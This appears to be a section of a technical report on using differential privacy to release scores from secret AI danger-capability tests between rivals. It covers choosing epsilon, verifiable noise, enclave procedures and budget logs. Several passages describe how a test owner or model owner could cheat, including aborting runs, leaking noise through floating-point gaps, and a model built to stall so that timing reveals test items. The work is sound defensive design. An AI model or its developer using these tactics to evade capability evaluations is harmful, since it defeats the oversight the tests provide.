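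Unlike the original Ladder, this algorithm is differentially private, with a delta, and it guarantees an accurate best-so-far score under any weighting the test allows, if the test is long enough. Allouah and Duchi don't specify the value of one constant in the noise formula. Even with that constant at its minimum, five submissions on four topics, with a 10-point error margin and a 5% chance of failure, would need over 400,000 items per topic to reduce the noise's standard deviation to 10 points. The algorithm serves mainly to prove how test sizes must grow, and they leave simpler mechanisms for realistic sizes as an open problem.

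### How test size has to grow with reuse

Their main theorem shows that the number of items needed for reliable best-so-far scores changes sharply as the number of criteria increases. For a fixed number of criteria, the items needed grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k, the items needed grow with the square root of k. Going from five submissions to 500 would multiply the requirement by about four under logarithmic growth and by ten under square-root growth.

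With many topics and freely chosen weights, almost every submission can be the best under some weighting, and each time one is, the answer reveals something about the particular items on the test. Naming only an approximate winner, without a score, doesn't avoid the resulting square-root growth.

Restricting the comparisons helps. If users can rank models on one topic at a time but can't combine topics, the lower bound reaches the square root of k only when there are about as many topics as submissions. Allouah and Duchi also repeated their routing attack with results released only if they met a minimum margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate from 93% to 67% with task-level feedback, and from 56% to 8% with one aggregate score. Larger margins can also hide real improvements.

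The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't tell from it whether four topics are enough for five submissions. It also covers only whether scores still reflect general ability after the test is reused, not whether they reveal the test's subjects.

### Simpler ways to improve accuracy

The owner of a 40-item test gains the most accuracy by releasing fewer scores. The noise scale is k/(Nε), so cutting the number of submissions, k, from five to one reduces it from 12.5 points to 2.5, as much as writing 160 new items would. With two submissions, the noise scale is 5 points. Model owners can do routine comparisons on public tests and save the secret test for a model they intend to deploy. Releasing one aggregate score also uses the privacy budget better than releasing a breakdown by topic.

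Partial credit can reduce sampling error, and it leaves the privacy noise unchanged as long as each item still scores between 0 and 1. If scores are spread evenly over 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 instead of over just 0 and 1, the sampling error on 40 items falls from 7.9 points to 5.6. The two sides would have to set the danger line again, because a model that solves 17 items and gets half credit on ten others would score 22 instead of 17. Partial credit can also backfire if safe and dangerous models both earn a lot of it, because their scores move closer together while the noise stays the same size.

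Repeated runs reduce only the randomness in the model's answers. For the model that always solves 12 items and has an even chance on ten others, averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation from 1.6 items to 0.5. With privacy noise at an epsilon of 1, the total standard deviation falls from 2.1 items to 1.5, and the chance of a false alarm falls from 7.5% to 2.8%. More runs cannot bring the total below 1.4 items, the standard deviation of the privacy noise alone.

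## Agreeing on epsilon between rivals

Once a test owner has written all the items it can afford and cut releases as far as it can, only a larger epsilon will make each score more accurate. Leaked items and wrong verdicts hurt different people, so those people will disagree about the right epsilon.

### Who gains and loses

Leakage harms the test owner and grows with epsilon. The test owner also wants to catch dangerous models, but it can do that with a noisy score by acting at a lower threshold. The harm from the noise then falls on compliant model owners, who face more false alarms as epsilon falls.

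The noise benefits an owner who has broken the agreement. If the owner's model solves 21 items, one over the danger line, the model passes 18% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 41% of the time at 0.2. The people such a model could harm are worse off when it passes, and most of them had no say in setting epsilon.

A rival can infer little about a model owner's motives from the epsilon the owner asks for or accepts. An owner who asks for a larger epsilon may be honest and afraid of false alarms, or may want to learn the test items. An owner who readily accepts a small epsilon may want the added noise to hide a dangerous model.

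Bargaining power also affects the choice of epsilon. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers currently take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so one who dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without repercussions. They add that a badly drafted legal requirement could reverse the imbalance. Epsilon would probably be large if the evaluator had no leverage and small if the developer had none. Researchers have proposed several more principled ways to choose epsilon, but none was designed for rivals.

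### Limiting what a rival may come to believe

Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough?*, start from the risk that the data's owner will tolerate. Suppose an attacker thinks n versions of the secret data equally likely, and the owner wants the attacker's confidence in any one version to stay at or below c. Their bound is

ε ≤ (Δf/Δv) × ln((n − 1)c/(1 − c)),

where Δf is the sensitivity and Δv is the largest difference between the exact answers that two of the versions would give.

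In one example, a school has records on four students, one of whom was on academic probation, and releases statistics about the other three. An attacker who knows all four records starts with a one-in-four chance of naming the student who was left out. To keep that chance at or below one in three, the bound limits epsilon to 0.38 for the average number of absences, 0.34 for the average year in school and 1.62 for the median number of absences. The right epsilon therefore depends on the data and the question, even when the privacy goal stays the same.

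For a count of solved items, Δf and Δv are both 1 in the worst case. If the model owner has narrowed item 23 down to two equally likely versions, and the test owner wants to keep the model owner's confidence in either one at or below 75%, the total epsilon can be at most ln 3, or about 1.1. Five submissions that split this evenly would get 0.22 each. If the model owner starts with ten equally likely versions instead, the same 75% limit allows a total epsilon of 3.3.

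The choice of epsilon depends heavily on what the rival already believes, which the test owner doesn't know. The rival won't volunteer this and has a reason to seem ignorant, because a rival that seems to know less gets a larger epsilon.

Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, avoid relying on a single starting belief. For each of several levels of risk before the release, the data's owner decides how much risk it would accept afterward. A test owner might let the rival's confidence rise to 75% if it started at 50%, but only to 20% if it started at 10%. The first limit allows an epsilon of up to 1.1 and the second up to 0.81, so the test owner would choose 0.81. This is safer, but it still considers only the test owner's interests, and neither calculation includes false alarms.

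### Putting a price on both harms

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, bring in the other side by counting everything in money. They consider a researcher who wants accurate results and participants who want compensation for the risk to their privacy. If a participant expects to lose E from exposure even without joining the study, joining raises that expected loss by at most (e^ε − 1)E. The researcher has to pay this to each of N participants out of a budget B, so

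(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B,

and the study must also reach its target accuracy.

Sometimes no epsilon meets both conditions. In one example, a researcher with $30,000 wants to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The participants are smokers who fear that their insurer will find out and charge them $1,274 more. They put the chance of this at 20% even if they don't take part, so E is about $255. Hsu and colleagues found no combination of epsilon and study size that worked.

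We can weigh leaks against false alarms on the 40-item test in the same way. Suppose that each item has a 10% chance of leaking by some other route and that its exposure costs the test owner $50,000, so E is $5,000. The worst-case added loss over 40 items is then $200,000 × (e^ε − 1). Suppose also that a false alarm costs the model owner $10 million in delays. For a model with 17 correct, the expected false-alarm cost of one release is $5 million × e^(−3ε). The total is smallest when e^(4ε) = 75, which gives an epsilon of about 1.08. At that value, leakage costs the test owner up to $389,000 and false alarms cost the model owner $196,000 on average.

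These prices are invented, but a tenfold change in either one moves the best epsilon by only 0.58. Two parties who disagree sharply about the prices may therefore end up fairly close on epsilon.

Each side has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and neither can audit the other's figures. The sum of their costs also leaves out the harm a missed violation does to everyone else. Hsu and colleagues assume that whoever benefits from the data pays whoever bears the risk. Two companies could write such payments into a contract, but a government may refuse to sell information about pathogens at any price.

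Other economic methods need many participants. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) proposes setting epsilon through an auction among the people who own the data. *Epsilon Voting* (Kohli and Laskowski, 2018) derives it from users' preferences. A secret test has one owner, so there are no competing sellers to hold the price down, and a vote between two rivals would end in a tie if they disagreed.

### Treating epsilon as a social choice

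In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) consider a government agency that chooses epsilon for the whole population. They treat privacy and accuracy as public goods because everyone in the data gets the same epsilon and everyone can use the same statistics. The agency should raise epsilon until the harm from a little more privacy loss equals the benefit from a little more accuracy.

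Abowd and Schmutte's main example is federal money for disadvantaged pupils. About 13,000 US school districts receive it according to counts of eligible children, so noise in the counts would send some money to the wrong districts. They priced privacy loss at $1,400 per child, based on the average cost of identity theft to its victims. The best epsilon was 2.52 with equal weight on privacy and accuracy, and 4.74 with more weight on accuracy. At 2.52, the typical error was $2,509 per district, or about 70 cents per pupil. An epsilon of 0.1 would have raised it to about $63,000 per district, or $18 per pupil.

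Suppose a planner releasing one count of solved items gives weight k to each unit of epsilon and weight b to each unit of squared error. Laplace noise has a variance of 2/ε², so the planner minimises kε + 2b/ε², and the best epsilon is the cube root of 4b/k. If k and b are equal, the best epsilon is 1.6. A planner who gives privacy ten times as much weight would choose 0.74, and one who gives accuracy ten times as much weight would choose 3.4.

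This method needs someone with the authority to set the weights. A national statistics agency answers to one legislature, but rival states have no common planner. A planner who added up both sides' welfare might also count the rival's gain from a leaked item as partly offsetting the test owner's loss. Squared error is a poor measure of harm here too, because an error that turns 10 correct answers into 12 changes nothing, while an error of the same size that turns 19 into 21 triggers an alarm.

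### What organisations have chosen

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines collects published epsilon values in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. The table shows some of them and omits the small deltas that several of these releases also use.

| Release | Epsilon | What that epsilon covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user |
| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | One user's data for one day |
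| Apple, emoji suggestions | 4 | One user's data for one day |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, human trafficking | 12 | One victim |
| Apple, new words typed by users | 16 | One user's data for one day |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, per analyst per month |

The last column matters as much as the numbers. Apple's epsilon of 4 for emoji resets every day, so the daily values add up to 120 over a 30-day month. LinkedIn uses an epsilon of only 0.15 per query, but lets an analyst make many queries.

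The US Census Bureau set its 2020 privacy budgets in rho, which is easy to add up under Gaussian noise. According to Desfontaines, it used a rho of 2.63 for the data that states use to draw voting districts and 19.776 for one of the detailed population files. With a delta of one in 100,000, these convert to epsilons of about 13.6 and 50 under the simple conversion in the section on budgets. The bureau defined neighbouring datasets as those that differ by the replacement of one record, the same definition used for a test with a fixed number of items.

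Organisations choose epsilon in very different ways. For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed 11 people at seven organisations about their systems. One organisation was considering epsilons of 1, 2 and 4 over a year, and another had an overall budget of 0.1, which a practitioner there called arbitrary. Almost all of them put usefulness first. Only one approach started with what an attacker could do and worked backwards to the protection needed.

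Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan therefore called on organisations to publish their epsilons, along with what each one protects, in a public registry. OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, now runs one, which Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) describe in a draft report for NIST. OpenDP says on its site that there are still few guidelines for deploying differential privacy. NIST's guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226, place epsilon at the top of a pyramid. Epsilon protects people only if the layers below it hold, including correct software and control over access to the raw data.

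Publishing epsilon would let third parties work out a capability test's error rates without weakening the noise. But if a test owner picks a smaller epsilon for more sensitive tests, the published value gives a clue to their contents. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation uses an epsilon of 2 for its regular statistics on editors but used 0.1 for a one-off release about Russian editors, which suggests that it thought them unusually at risk. A test owner can avoid this by using the same epsilon for all its tests.

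### Do large epsilons protect anything?

Some leading experts on differential privacy doubt how well it works in practice. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan warn that a large epsilon can amount to "privacy theatre", and Cummings and colleagues write that many large deployments ended up with parameters that offer little if any meaningful privacy.

Defenders can reply that epsilon describes the worst case. As Abowd and Schmutte note, the actual loss depends on the data, the published statistics and what else an attacker can find. Cummings and colleagues say that simulated attacks sometimes suggest much better protection than anyone can prove, but they caution that one attack's failure doesn't indicate whether the next will fail.

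Even the weak formal protection of a large epsilon may be better than none. Using only the 2010 census tables, which were published without formal protection, the Census Bureau reconstructed records for all 308.7 million people counted. It then matched them with commercial data and confirmed the identities of 52 million.

These replies are less convincing for a secret test. The model owner designs the model that runs on the items, so it can deliberately create something close to the worst case, such as the model that answers only virology questions. The census also spreads its epsilon over a vast number of counts, while a test owner may use all of it on a few. At an epsilon of 5, rounding one released count to the nearest whole number gives the exact count 92% of the time. At 13.6, it does so 99.9% of the time, so a test owner who copied the census figure for a single score would in effect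 publish the exact score.

A second objection applies to this whole use of differential privacy. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan consider the method the wrong tool for small datasets, and suggest that legal limits on access and use can sometimes work better. A forty-item test is a very small dataset. Their warning seems right for five scores that share an epsilon of 1, but too strong for a single score with the same epsilon, where the noise reduces precision about as much as dropping seven items would. Legal limits also depend on a court or regulator that both sides will obey, and hostile states may not have one.

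### Who should decide

The test owner could set epsilon alone. It knows best what each item is worth, and nobody else would need to see the items. But it doesn't bear the consequences of false alarms, so it will tend to set epsilon too low. In that case, a model owner should at least ask for a guaranteed minimum epsilon.

A neutral body could choose epsilon instead. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a neutral intermediary that would see the whole evaluation, but they expect political difficulty because model owners would have to give up some control and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. A body that only sets epsilon needs less trust, since it never has to see the weights or the items. But it would have to rely on the test owner's account of how sensitive the items are.

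If each side tests the other's models, they could agree to use the same epsilon for both tests. A side that demands a small epsilon to protect its own test items also gets noisier scores for its rival's models, which discourages extreme demands. This works well when the two tests are alike.

If two rivals' tests differ in size, using the same epsilon for both gives the rivals unequal terms. Suppose side A tests B's models on 40 items, side B tests A's models on 400, and each releases one score at an epsilon of 1. The noise has a scale of 2.5 percentage points on A's test and 0.25 points on B's, so B learns what A's models can do ten times as precisely as A learns what B's can do. A compliant model from B that is 7.5 points below the danger line has a 2.5% chance of setting off a false alarm on A's test, while a similar model from A would almost never set one off on B's.

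To match B's accuracy, A would need an epsilon of 10, which would leave its items almost unprotected. Or B could lower its epsilon to 0.1 to match A's accuracy. B therefore gets better information when protection is equal and better protection when accuracy is equal. A can remove this disadvantage only by writing more items.

The items may also differ in value. If A's items describe unpatched software flaws and B's ask about textbook chemistry, the same shift in a rival's odds harms A far more. The rivals may also submit different numbers of models. If B submits ten and A submits two, each at an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon is 10 for A's items and 2 for B's. An agreement between equals should therefore set the total epsilon as well as the epsilon per release.

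### Starting from error rates

Negotiators unfamiliar with epsilon can say how often they would tolerate a false alarm, and a statistician can derive epsilon from their answer. *Differential Privacy* (2015), which shares its main title with the earlier paper by Hsu and colleagues, describes the closest published method. Users choose an error range and a confidence level, which are easier to understand than epsilon. For a count with Laplace noise, an error of at most 3 items with 95% confidence requires an epsilon of ln(20)/3, or about 1.

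Rivals care more about errors that trigger action. Suppose they agree that a model three items below the danger line should set off a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Laplace noise adds 3 or more with probability ½e^(−3ε), so

½e^(−3ε) ≤ 0.05, which means ε ≥ ln(10)/3 ≈ 0.77.

Whole-number noise needs a slightly larger epsilon, about 0.88.

Five releases at 0.77 use a total of 3.84. A rival who starts from even odds about item 23 could become 98% confident. If the test owner finds that too much, its limit determines how many releases the two sides can have.

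| Highest confidence the test owner accepts, from a 50% start | Total epsilon | Releases at 0.77 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 5 |

This calculation protects only the model owner from errors. To limit missed violations too, the test owner has to act at a lower score. If the agreement allows a false-alarm rate of a for a model d items below the line and a missed-violation rate of b for a model at the line, the two requirements together give

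ε = (ln(1/(2a)) + ln(1/(2b)))/d.

With both rates at 5% and a gap of three items, five releases at the epsilon of 1.54 found earlier would use a total of 7.7, which is far too much for most secrets. If the two sides accept 10% for each rate, epsilon falls to 1.07 per release. If they double the length of the test, the same percentage gap spans six items, and an epsilon of 0.77 per release is enough to keep both rates at 5%.

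A negotiation could proceed in this order:

1. The two sides agree on a danger line, on how far below it a model should be reasonably safe from false alarms, and on both error rates.
2. They calculate epsilon for one release.
3. They multiply it by the number of releases, including any appeals.
4. The test owner compares the total with the most it will accept.
5. If the total is too high, they cut the number of releases, lengthen the test or accept more errors, and calculate again.

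The rivals should agree on epsilon before either knows how its models will score. Otherwise, a model owner who insists on a low false-alarm rate for models one item below the threshold may reveal that its own model falls there.

A model owner can also ask for a higher threshold for action instead of a larger epsilon. Both negotiators may like this because it reduces false alarms without exposing any test items, but it also lets a larger share of dangerous models pass. Third parties therefore have a reason to insist that the agreement publicly state the rates of both false alarms and missed dangerous models.

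Under this procedure, the test owner must still judge privately how much leakage it can tolerate. Its advantage is that each side argues about the harm it actually suffers, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

### What proposals for AI agreements say about results

Work on verifying international AI agreements has concentrated on protecting what goes into an evaluation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe evaluations in an enclave or in a data centre that both sides trust. They also imagine an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that would work with both sides' secrets and output only a result that is not sensitive. In discussing evaluations, they cover how the weights and prompts might leak, but not how much the result could reveal about the prompts. As the coronavirus comparison showed, nobody can assume that a score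 is not sensitive.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a model must score below a set level on a particular risk evaluation. With noisy scores, the rule is ambiguous unless the agreement states whether it applies to the exact score or the released one, and the privacy guarantee holds only if it applies to the released one.

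Baker and colleagues also propose six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. With several layers in place, a released score of 20 could lead to interviews or a closer look at other evidence rather than straight to a sanction, so a false alarm would do less damage. In the example with invented prices, cutting the cost of a false alarm from $10 million to $1 million lowers the best epsilon from 1.08 to 0.5.

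### Measurement error in arms control

Nuclear rivals have had to agree on uncertain measurements before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country could predict the yield of its own tests exactly, so they agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about such breaches.

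Measuring the other side's tests caused more trouble. Seismic estimates could be off by a factor of about two, and in the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations based on estimates that many seismologists disputed. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on a protocol allowing measurements close to the explosion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets its error rates in advance. According to its safeguards glossary, it usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many false anomalies inspectors have to investigate. It also plans inspections around a chosen probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

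A test owner could borrow the ideas of agreeing on a tolerance for small breaches and fixing error rates beforehand. Its position is easier in one respect, because everyone can know the exact distribution of the noise in a differentially private score, whereas the American and Soviet governments argued for years about whether differences in geology biased the seismic estimates.

In another respect, agreeing on epsilon is harder than agreeing on nuclear verification. Better instruments made yield estimates more accurate without revealing more about the instruments, and an inspector who doubts a reading can weigh the plutonium again. But a test owner who reruns a doubtful evaluation uses more of the privacy budget for the same 40 items.

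## Running the release so that both sides can trust it

Two rivals who agree on an epsilon of 1 still need to know that the released score contains the agreed amount of noise and no other change. A test owner that wants to stop a rival's launch could add 3 to the score of a model that got 17 items right, bringing it to the danger line of 20. A model owner could lower a dangerous model's score, or arrange for too little noise so that the score reveals more about the test items.

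Neither side can detect this by looking at the score. With whole-number noise at an epsilon of 1, an honest release for a model with 17 correct is exactly 20 about 2.3% of the time, so a score of 20 is unusual but not proof of dishonesty. Publishing the noise would show whether the release was honest, but anyone could then subtract it to recover the exact count. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, say that the noise gives a dishonest publisher a "perfect alibi". In their example, a server counting votes on pizza toppings biases the result towards pineapple and attributes the difference to noise. Even many releases would reveal such a bias only to someone who knows the exact counts. Both sides therefore have to check the procedure that produces the score.

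### The order of operations

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for this exact task. The sequence below combines the enclave evaluations described earlier with safeguards from research on verifiable noise.

1. **Commit.** The test owner commits to the items and the scoring code, and the model owner commits to the model. Both sign a readable statement of epsilon, the total budget, the noise distribution and the released score that triggers action.
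2. **Check.** Each side verifies the fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. **Reserve.** The enclave records the epsilon for this run in a shared log before it loads any items.
4. **Run.** The enclave tests the model and counts the solved items.
5. **Draw.** The enclave draws the noise once and adds it to the count.
6. **Record and release.** The enclave logs that the run finished, then sends the noisy score to both sides at the same moment. If the agreement entitles the test owner to the exact score, the enclave sends that separately.
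7. **Delete.** The host shuts the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

To make a commitment, the sender combines a secret with a random number and publishes the result, which reveals nothing about the secret but prevents the sender from changing it later. The random number is essential because without it, anyone could check a guess at the secret by hashing it. Schnabl and colleagues publish plain hashes of the test and the model, which was harmless with public benchmarks. On a secret test, a model owner who had two candidates for item 23 and knew the other 39 items word for word could hash both versions of the test and see which hash matched. The noise added to the score would not prevent this at any epsilon.

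In Trask and colleagues' software check, each side sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the signed report must include so that a host can't replay an old report from unaltered software. The fingerprint identifies the software only if outsiders can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same fingerprint. A single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is closed-source, so both sides still have to trust the manufacturer.

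### Drawing noise that neither side controls

The enclave could simply draw the noise itself. This costs nothing extra, but both sides then depend on the chip's random-number generator.

The two sides can remove that dependence by supplying the randomness together. Each side commits to a secret random number between 0 and some large number q, then sends it to the enclave. The enclave adds the two numbers, subtracts q if the sum is q or more, and uses the result to seed a pseudorandom generator, which produces the noise. If either side chose its number at random, every seed is equally likely, whatever the other side did. Neither side knows the other's number, so neither can predict the noise or subtract it. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) uses a similar sum of two seeds, but its server learns both. The method takes only a few messages. The enclave must still keep the combined seed secret, and the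 protection assumes that nobody can break the generator.

Having each side draw its own noise and the enclave add the two amounts would be a mistake. A test owner could send "3" and call it a random draw. Each side could also subtract its own noise from the released score, as Fu and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, so the other side's noise has to be large enough to protect the items on its own. Using two full Laplace draws at an epsilon of 1 would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 items to 2.

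### Proving that the noise is honest

Verifiable differential privacy replaces trust in the noise software with a mathematical proof. In Biswas and Cormode's protocol, the party that publishes the score is the prover and the party that checks it is the verifier:

1. The prover chooses a list of private coins, each 0 or 1, and commits to them. It proves that every commitment contains a 0 or a 1 without revealing which.
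2. The two parties then toss a public coin for each private one.
3. Wherever the public coin shows 1, the prover flips its private coin.
4. The prover adds up the resulting coins, adds the sum to the exact count and publishes the total.
5. The verifier combines the commitments into a commitment to the total, without opening any of them, and checks that it matches.

The public coins make the noise fair even if the prover chose its private coins dishonestly, and the private coins keep the noise secret. The same kind of proof can show that every item score is 0 or 1, which confirms the sensitivity.

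Computation takes little time at this scale. For 262,144 coins, Biswas and Cormode needed 6.6 seconds to create the proofs, 6.7 to check them and 5 to toss the public coins, not counting network delays. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, their formula requires only about 1,200 coins, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of 17 items. That formula is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 62 coins are enough. Even so, the standard deviation is 3.9 items, nearly three times that of Laplace noise.

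Sun and He's system proves that a server drew whole-number Laplace noise, which suits a short test better than the coin method's noise. They report that it creates proofs between 50 and 4 million times faster than the coin method, with the largest gains at very small epsilons. For one score at an epsilon of 1, its smaller noise matters more than its speed. Their analysis assumes that the verifier follows the rules but may try to learn more from what it sees.

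In both systems the prover knows the noise, and therefore the exact score, so a test owner can be the prover but a model owner cannot. The proof also takes the committed item scores as given, so an enclave or a trusted grader still has to certify that the model achieved them.

The two sides can do without a prover by drawing the noise through secure computation, in which each machine holds a share that reveals nothing about the noise by itself. Fu and Wang measured about 19 seconds for one Laplace draw with an older method over a simulated long-distance network. Their sampler was up to 1,300 times faster when it drew 1,024 numbers together. It keeps the noise secret as long as the parties follow the protocol and at least one keeps its share private.

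| Method | Extra cost | Who knows the noise | What both sides still trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave draws the noise | None | Nobody, if the enclave is secure | The chip, its random numbers and the code |
| Enclave combines two seeds | A few messages | Nobody, if the enclave is secure | The chip and the code |
| Proof with coin noise | Little computing, but almost three times the noise | The prover | The cryptography and the source of the item scores |
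| Proof with whole-number Laplace noise | More complex software | The prover | The same, plus a verifier that follows the rules |
| Secure joint computation | More messages and complex software | Nobody, unless the parties pool their shares | Each other to follow the protocol, and the source of the count |

If the evaluation already runs in an enclave, combined seeds are probably the best choice, because the other methods still need something to show that the count is correct. A proof is more useful when the test owner's staff grade the answers outside the enclave and publish the noisy score themselves.

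### Samplers that give away the exact score

Anyone who learns the noise can recover the exact score, and nobody can detect this from the released number. Reviewers have to look for places where the noise could leak, such as debugging logs, crash reports and saved seeds. Timing can also reveal it. A sampler that keeps tossing a coin until it gets tails takes longer to produce large noise, so the enclave should release every score at a fixed time.

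A less obvious leak comes from the way computers store decimals. A standard Laplace sampler picks a random fraction and takes its logarithm. The computer can represent only some fractions, so the logarithms have gaps between them. Adding the noise to 17 puts the gaps in different places than adding it to 16, so some released values are possible from only one of the two counts. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that an attacker can exploit this. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019) explains that the lowest-order bits of the noisy result can reveal the exact answer. A score that appears as 17.83 may be stored with fifteen digits, so it can be less safe than it looks.

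Suppose, for simplicity, that the software draws whole-number noise at a scale of 1 and multiplies it by 5 to get the scale for an epsilon of 0.2. The noise is then always a multiple of 5. An exact count of 17 can produce 12, 17 or 22, while a count of 16 can produce 11, 16 or 21, so a released score of 22 rules out 16. Fu and Wang found this flaw, on a much finer grid, in six published designs for joint noise. They rebuilt the samplers of two of them and could tell neighbouring datasets apart almost every time once the multiplier reached 2. A smaller epsilon, which is meant to strengthen privacy, makes the flaw worse because it requires a larger multiplier.

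The remedy is to draw noise of the right size directly as a whole number. The software generates two non-negative whole numbers and subtracts one from the other. It builds each number in binary, with one biased coin per digit. The coin for the digit worth 2^i comes up 1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(2^i × ε)).

At an epsilon of 1, the probability is 26.9% for the ones digit, 11.9% for the twos, 1.8% for the fours, 0.03% for the eights and about one in 9 million for the sixteens. Stopping at the sixteens digit cuts off the largest possible values, which adds a delta equal to the product of the five probabilities, about 2 × 10^−14. The software also has to store each probability precisely enough, since rounding it shifts epsilon slightly.

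Releasing only whole numbers does not guarantee privacy. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) warns that similar gaps can affect discrete distributions. For scores that must keep their decimals, Mironov's fix is to round the noisy result to a fixed grid and cut off extreme values. Later repairs have a mixed record. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes new attacks on existing libraries and notes that the method in Google's library adds a small delta.

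### Aborted runs

The host's ability to switch off the enclave is a serious weakness if the host sees the score first. The host could discard a result it dislikes, blame a power cut and run the test again. At an epsilon of 1 per run, a model with 21 correct answers has an 18% chance of passing on a single try, but an 87% chance if the host can try up to ten times. Those tries can use a total epsilon of 10.

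Proofs of honest noise do not prevent this. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) studies a related problem, in which many people add noise to their own data before reporting it. A proof shows how someone computed a report, but not why they chose to send it. In Sun and colleagues' protocol, each person commits to their data and their share of the randomness before the server reveals its share. Each person then has only one possible report, which they can withhold but not redraw. An older system also prevents selective withholding by hiding the report from the person who sends it, but each side must compute for more than 20 minutes to produce a single yes-or-no answer.

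An enclave can hide the score from its host with much less overhead, by keeping it encrypted until both sides can read it. The host can still stop a run, but it has to decide without knowing the result, unless it gets hints some other way. For example, a model owner that hosts the enclave could build a model that stalls on virology items, then time the run. Giving every item the same fixed time slot prevents this.

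After an abort, it is safer to give each run its own committed seeds and its own charge against the budget than to reuse the same seeds. Reusing them would keep the noise the same, but if the model's answers vary, the exact count may differ between runs, and subtracting one score from the other would cancel the noise.

### A log that survives a restart

A restarted enclave may have no record of how much privacy budget earlier runs used. Schnabl and colleagues' enclaves start each session with empty memory and no permanent storage. This prevents old prompts from leaking, but it also erases any record of the budget. Saving the record to the host's disk does not help, because the host can restore an older copy. Schnabl and colleagues include such rollbacks among the attacks they consider, but they leave replay prevention out of the protocols they describe.

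The budget therefore needs to be kept in an append-only log, where the parties can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would break every later link. Before loading any items, the enclave sends the log a fresh random number and gets back the latest entry, signed together with that number. It checks that enough budget remains, writes the new charge and waits for confirmation. If any step fails, the enclave stops.

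The log for the running example might begin as follows, with a total epsilon of 1 and 0.2 for each run.

| Event | Charge | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submission 1 starts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Submission 1: score released | 0 | 0.8 |
| Submission 2 starts | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Submission 2: enclave stops without a score | 0 | 0.6 |
| Submission 2 starts again | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An enclave restored from an old copy might have a file that shows the whole budget remaining. The log would show 0.4, and the enclave would use that figure.

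The aborted run counts against the privacy budget, even though a run that produced no output used no privacy, because the log cannot distinguish a real power cut from a host that somehow saw the score and cut the power. Deducting each run's share in advance keeps the total valid in both cases. However, one genuine breakdown then leaves four scores instead of five. The two sides could plan for this by dividing the budget into six runs, which raises the noise scale from 5 items to 6.

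A hostile test owner that hosts the enclave could also abort runs to use up its rival's submissions. The agreement should therefore specify who supplies new items after repeated aborts. It should also specify that a missing score never counts as a pass, because otherwise a model owner that hosts the enclave could pass by stopping every run.

Whoever keeps the log could show different versions to different people, so both sides should hold copies and sign every new entry. Neither can then rewrite the record alone. Either side can block further testing by refusing to sign, but a rival who wants to block testing can usually do so anyway by dropping out.

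### Rehearsals and audits

Before any secret items are loaded, the two sides can rehearse with 40 public questions and a dummy model that solves exactly 17 of them. They grade it once and repeat only the noise step 10,000 times. At an epsilon of 1, about 4,600 releases should be exactly 17, about 1,700 each should be 16 and 18, and about 360 should be 20 or higher. They then replace one solved item with a failed one, which should shift the distribution of releases down by one. The rehearsal should also include dummy models that crash, refuse questions or try to save notes between items.

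The parts of the software are worth testing separately. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a tool that does this and reports previously unknown privacy violations in several popular libraries, including Opacus and Diffprivlib. Some came from sensitivities that the software had miscalculated while preparing the data, which an audit of the noise alone would have missed.

Passing a statistical test is weak evidence that the noise is correct. Fu and Wang compared 4,096 draws from their sampler with the intended distribution, using a standard test of overall shape, and found no sign of a difference. A sampler with the multiplication flaw would probably also pass. With eight binary places after the point, the flaw shifts the cumulative distribution by about 0.2 percentage points, while a test on 4,096 draws can detect only shifts of about 2 points or more. Checking which values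 the sampler can produce at all would be more useful.

Rare faults are even harder to detect. If the software skips the noise once in 10,000 runs on average, a rehearsal of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of never triggering the fault. Even if the fault occurs, the software outputs the true score, 17, just as it does when the noise drawn is zero. Cummings and colleagues note more generally that audits based on attacks give only a lower limit on how much a system leaks.

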